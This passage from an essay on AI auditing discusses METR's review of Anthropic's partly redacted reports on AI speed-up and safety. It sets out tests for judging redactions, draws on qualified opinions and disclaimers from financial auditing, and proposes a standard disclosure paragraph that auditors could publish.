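The measures that METR found most informative are not public, but some much weaker evidence is. Staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

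METR's access still allowed it to tell readers something that Anthropic's public report had left out. Brinsa recounts that the public version, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it made the speed-up sound further from twofold than Anthropic's own figures indicated.

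Qualifications also get lost after publication. According to the AP's (2026) summary, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is close to METR's central estimate, but it omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. A reader who doubts the headline cannot get most of the evidence behind it.

### Judging a redaction

Anthropic says it keeps safety information private when it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The November redactions were for commercial reasons. METR quotes Anthropic as saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

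Anthropic benefits from keeping such information from its competitors, but the explanation may also be right about safety. If fast progress is dangerous, a report that taught other companies to go faster would make things worse. But the public also needs to know how Anthropic is speeding up in order to judge the danger.

METR used four tests to judge redactions in 2025, when Anthropic gave it both versions of the sabotage report and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered:

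- **Scope:** how much the developer removed, and what kind of material it was. Anthropic had made relatively small cuts, mostly to technical details about training, and had marked each one.
- **Justification:** whether the stated reasons were good ones. METR agreed that everything removed was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse.
- **Balance:** whether the developer's legitimate interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing. METR thought publication would have brought little benefit, or would have done harm.
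- **Materiality:** whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The materiality test is too narrow as written, because an auditor may also agree with a developer for reasons nobody else can see. METR applied the test more broadly, reporting that the estimates of effective compute and some details about the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were material to its assessment, although they mostly supported Anthropic's case. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared.

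The November redactions do much worse on these tests because they covered most of the key evidence and were plainly material. METR recorded Anthropic's justification without endorsing it and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. This doesn't prove that Anthropic should have published everything, since a recipe for a weapon would also be material to an audit and nobody should publish it. But the more a conclusion depends on a redacted passage, the better the reason for redacting it should be. A judge would weigh that reason in court, but Anthropic made the November decision alone, and METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

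A developer could often protect its secrets in ways that weaken the evidence less. It might allow a rough range instead of an exact figure, since a competitor learns less from knowing that algorithms improved quickly than from knowing how they were improved. It could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a year, when competitors would probably have less use for them.

None of the four tests catches evidence that a developer leaves out of its report from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which it only summarised. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate. An auditor should apply the same tests to a summary as to a redacted paragraph, because both keep evidence from the reader.

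### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

Financial auditors have standard ways to tell readers that they could not check something. Under the American standard AS 3105, an auditor who lacks evidence on a limited matter may give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that matter. If the gap is so serious that the auditor cannot form an opinion, they issue a disclaimer. A qualified opinion might be enough if the oven manufacturer's auditor could not count the stock in one small warehouse, but the auditor would ordinarily have to disclaim if the manufacturer itself significantly restricted the audit.

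Statements like these can be useful warnings. In April 2020, two months before Wirecard collapsed, the accounting firm KPMG published a special investigation of the company. KPMG could not establish whether much of the revenue Wirecard attributed to outside partners existed, partly because it had not received the necessary documents. Wirecard stressed that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. Investors paid more attention to what KPMG had been unable to check, and the share price fell by about a quarter that day.

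An auditor's disclaimer of opinion has less effect when it brings no consequences. The US Department of Defense received one in each of its first seven full audits, from 2018 to 2024, and kept operating. A listed company has a stronger reason to cooperate with its auditor, because the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept accounts that carry a disclaimer.

As part of its November work, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could have issued a disclaimer, as an accountant would in that position, stating that the client had restricted the work and giving no opinion on the matter.

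The redactions are a different problem because they kept evidence from METR's readers but not from METR. Readers of company accounts also get the auditor's opinion without the working papers. They mostly accept it because auditors follow shared accounting rules and government-backed inspectors can read the papers. Cotra argues that because the science of AI risk is still so unsettled, evaluators should instead publish as much of their evidence as possible and let other scientists draw their own conclusions. Outsiders could then also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

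Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts it had used, and Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment fell far short of that standard. Until developers allow more disclosure, someone other than METR should at least read the redacted parts, which a second auditor could do under the same confidentiality terms. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

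### A model paragraph for auditors

An AI auditor should therefore tell readers what it was unable to check and what it checked but cannot show them. One paragraph could do this in every report. An auditor might write the following about the invented developer that claimed to block 98% of requests for help with a known biological weapon:

> We made 14 written requests for evidence about this claim. The developer supplied what we asked for in 12 cases and refused in two. It would not give us copies of the requests that defeated its safeguard, because they could help an attacker. Instead, one of our specialists read 50 test records that we chose at random, on the developer's premises. The developer also refused to let us interview the engineer who maintains the safeguard and gave no reason, and we have counted this against the claim. We tested the safeguard with 400 requests of our own, and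 it blocked 372 (93%). We assumed without checking that customers use the version we tested and that the safeguard covers all traffic. The developer redacted two passages of this report. One describes our test requests and does not affect our conclusion. The other gives the developer's failure rate by type of request, and our conclusion partly depends on it. We agree that the safeguard blocks most such requests. We do not accept the claimed figure of 98%, and we give no opinion on whether the safeguard covers all traffic.

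The paragraph would not help an attacker or a competitor, so a developer would have little reason to object on those grounds. It would also have been useful in early 2026, when Anthropic wrongly believed that its classifiers covered all traffic. An auditor who listed that belief among the things taken on trust would not have known it was false, but one of the vendors' workers might have read the list and recognized the error.

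The contract should guarantee the auditor's right to publish this paragraph, whatever else the developer redacts. In November, METR could already disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A fixed form would also cover refused requests and unverified answers. This would spare the auditor some awkward decisions, because refusals would appear in the report even if the auditor worried about not being invited back.
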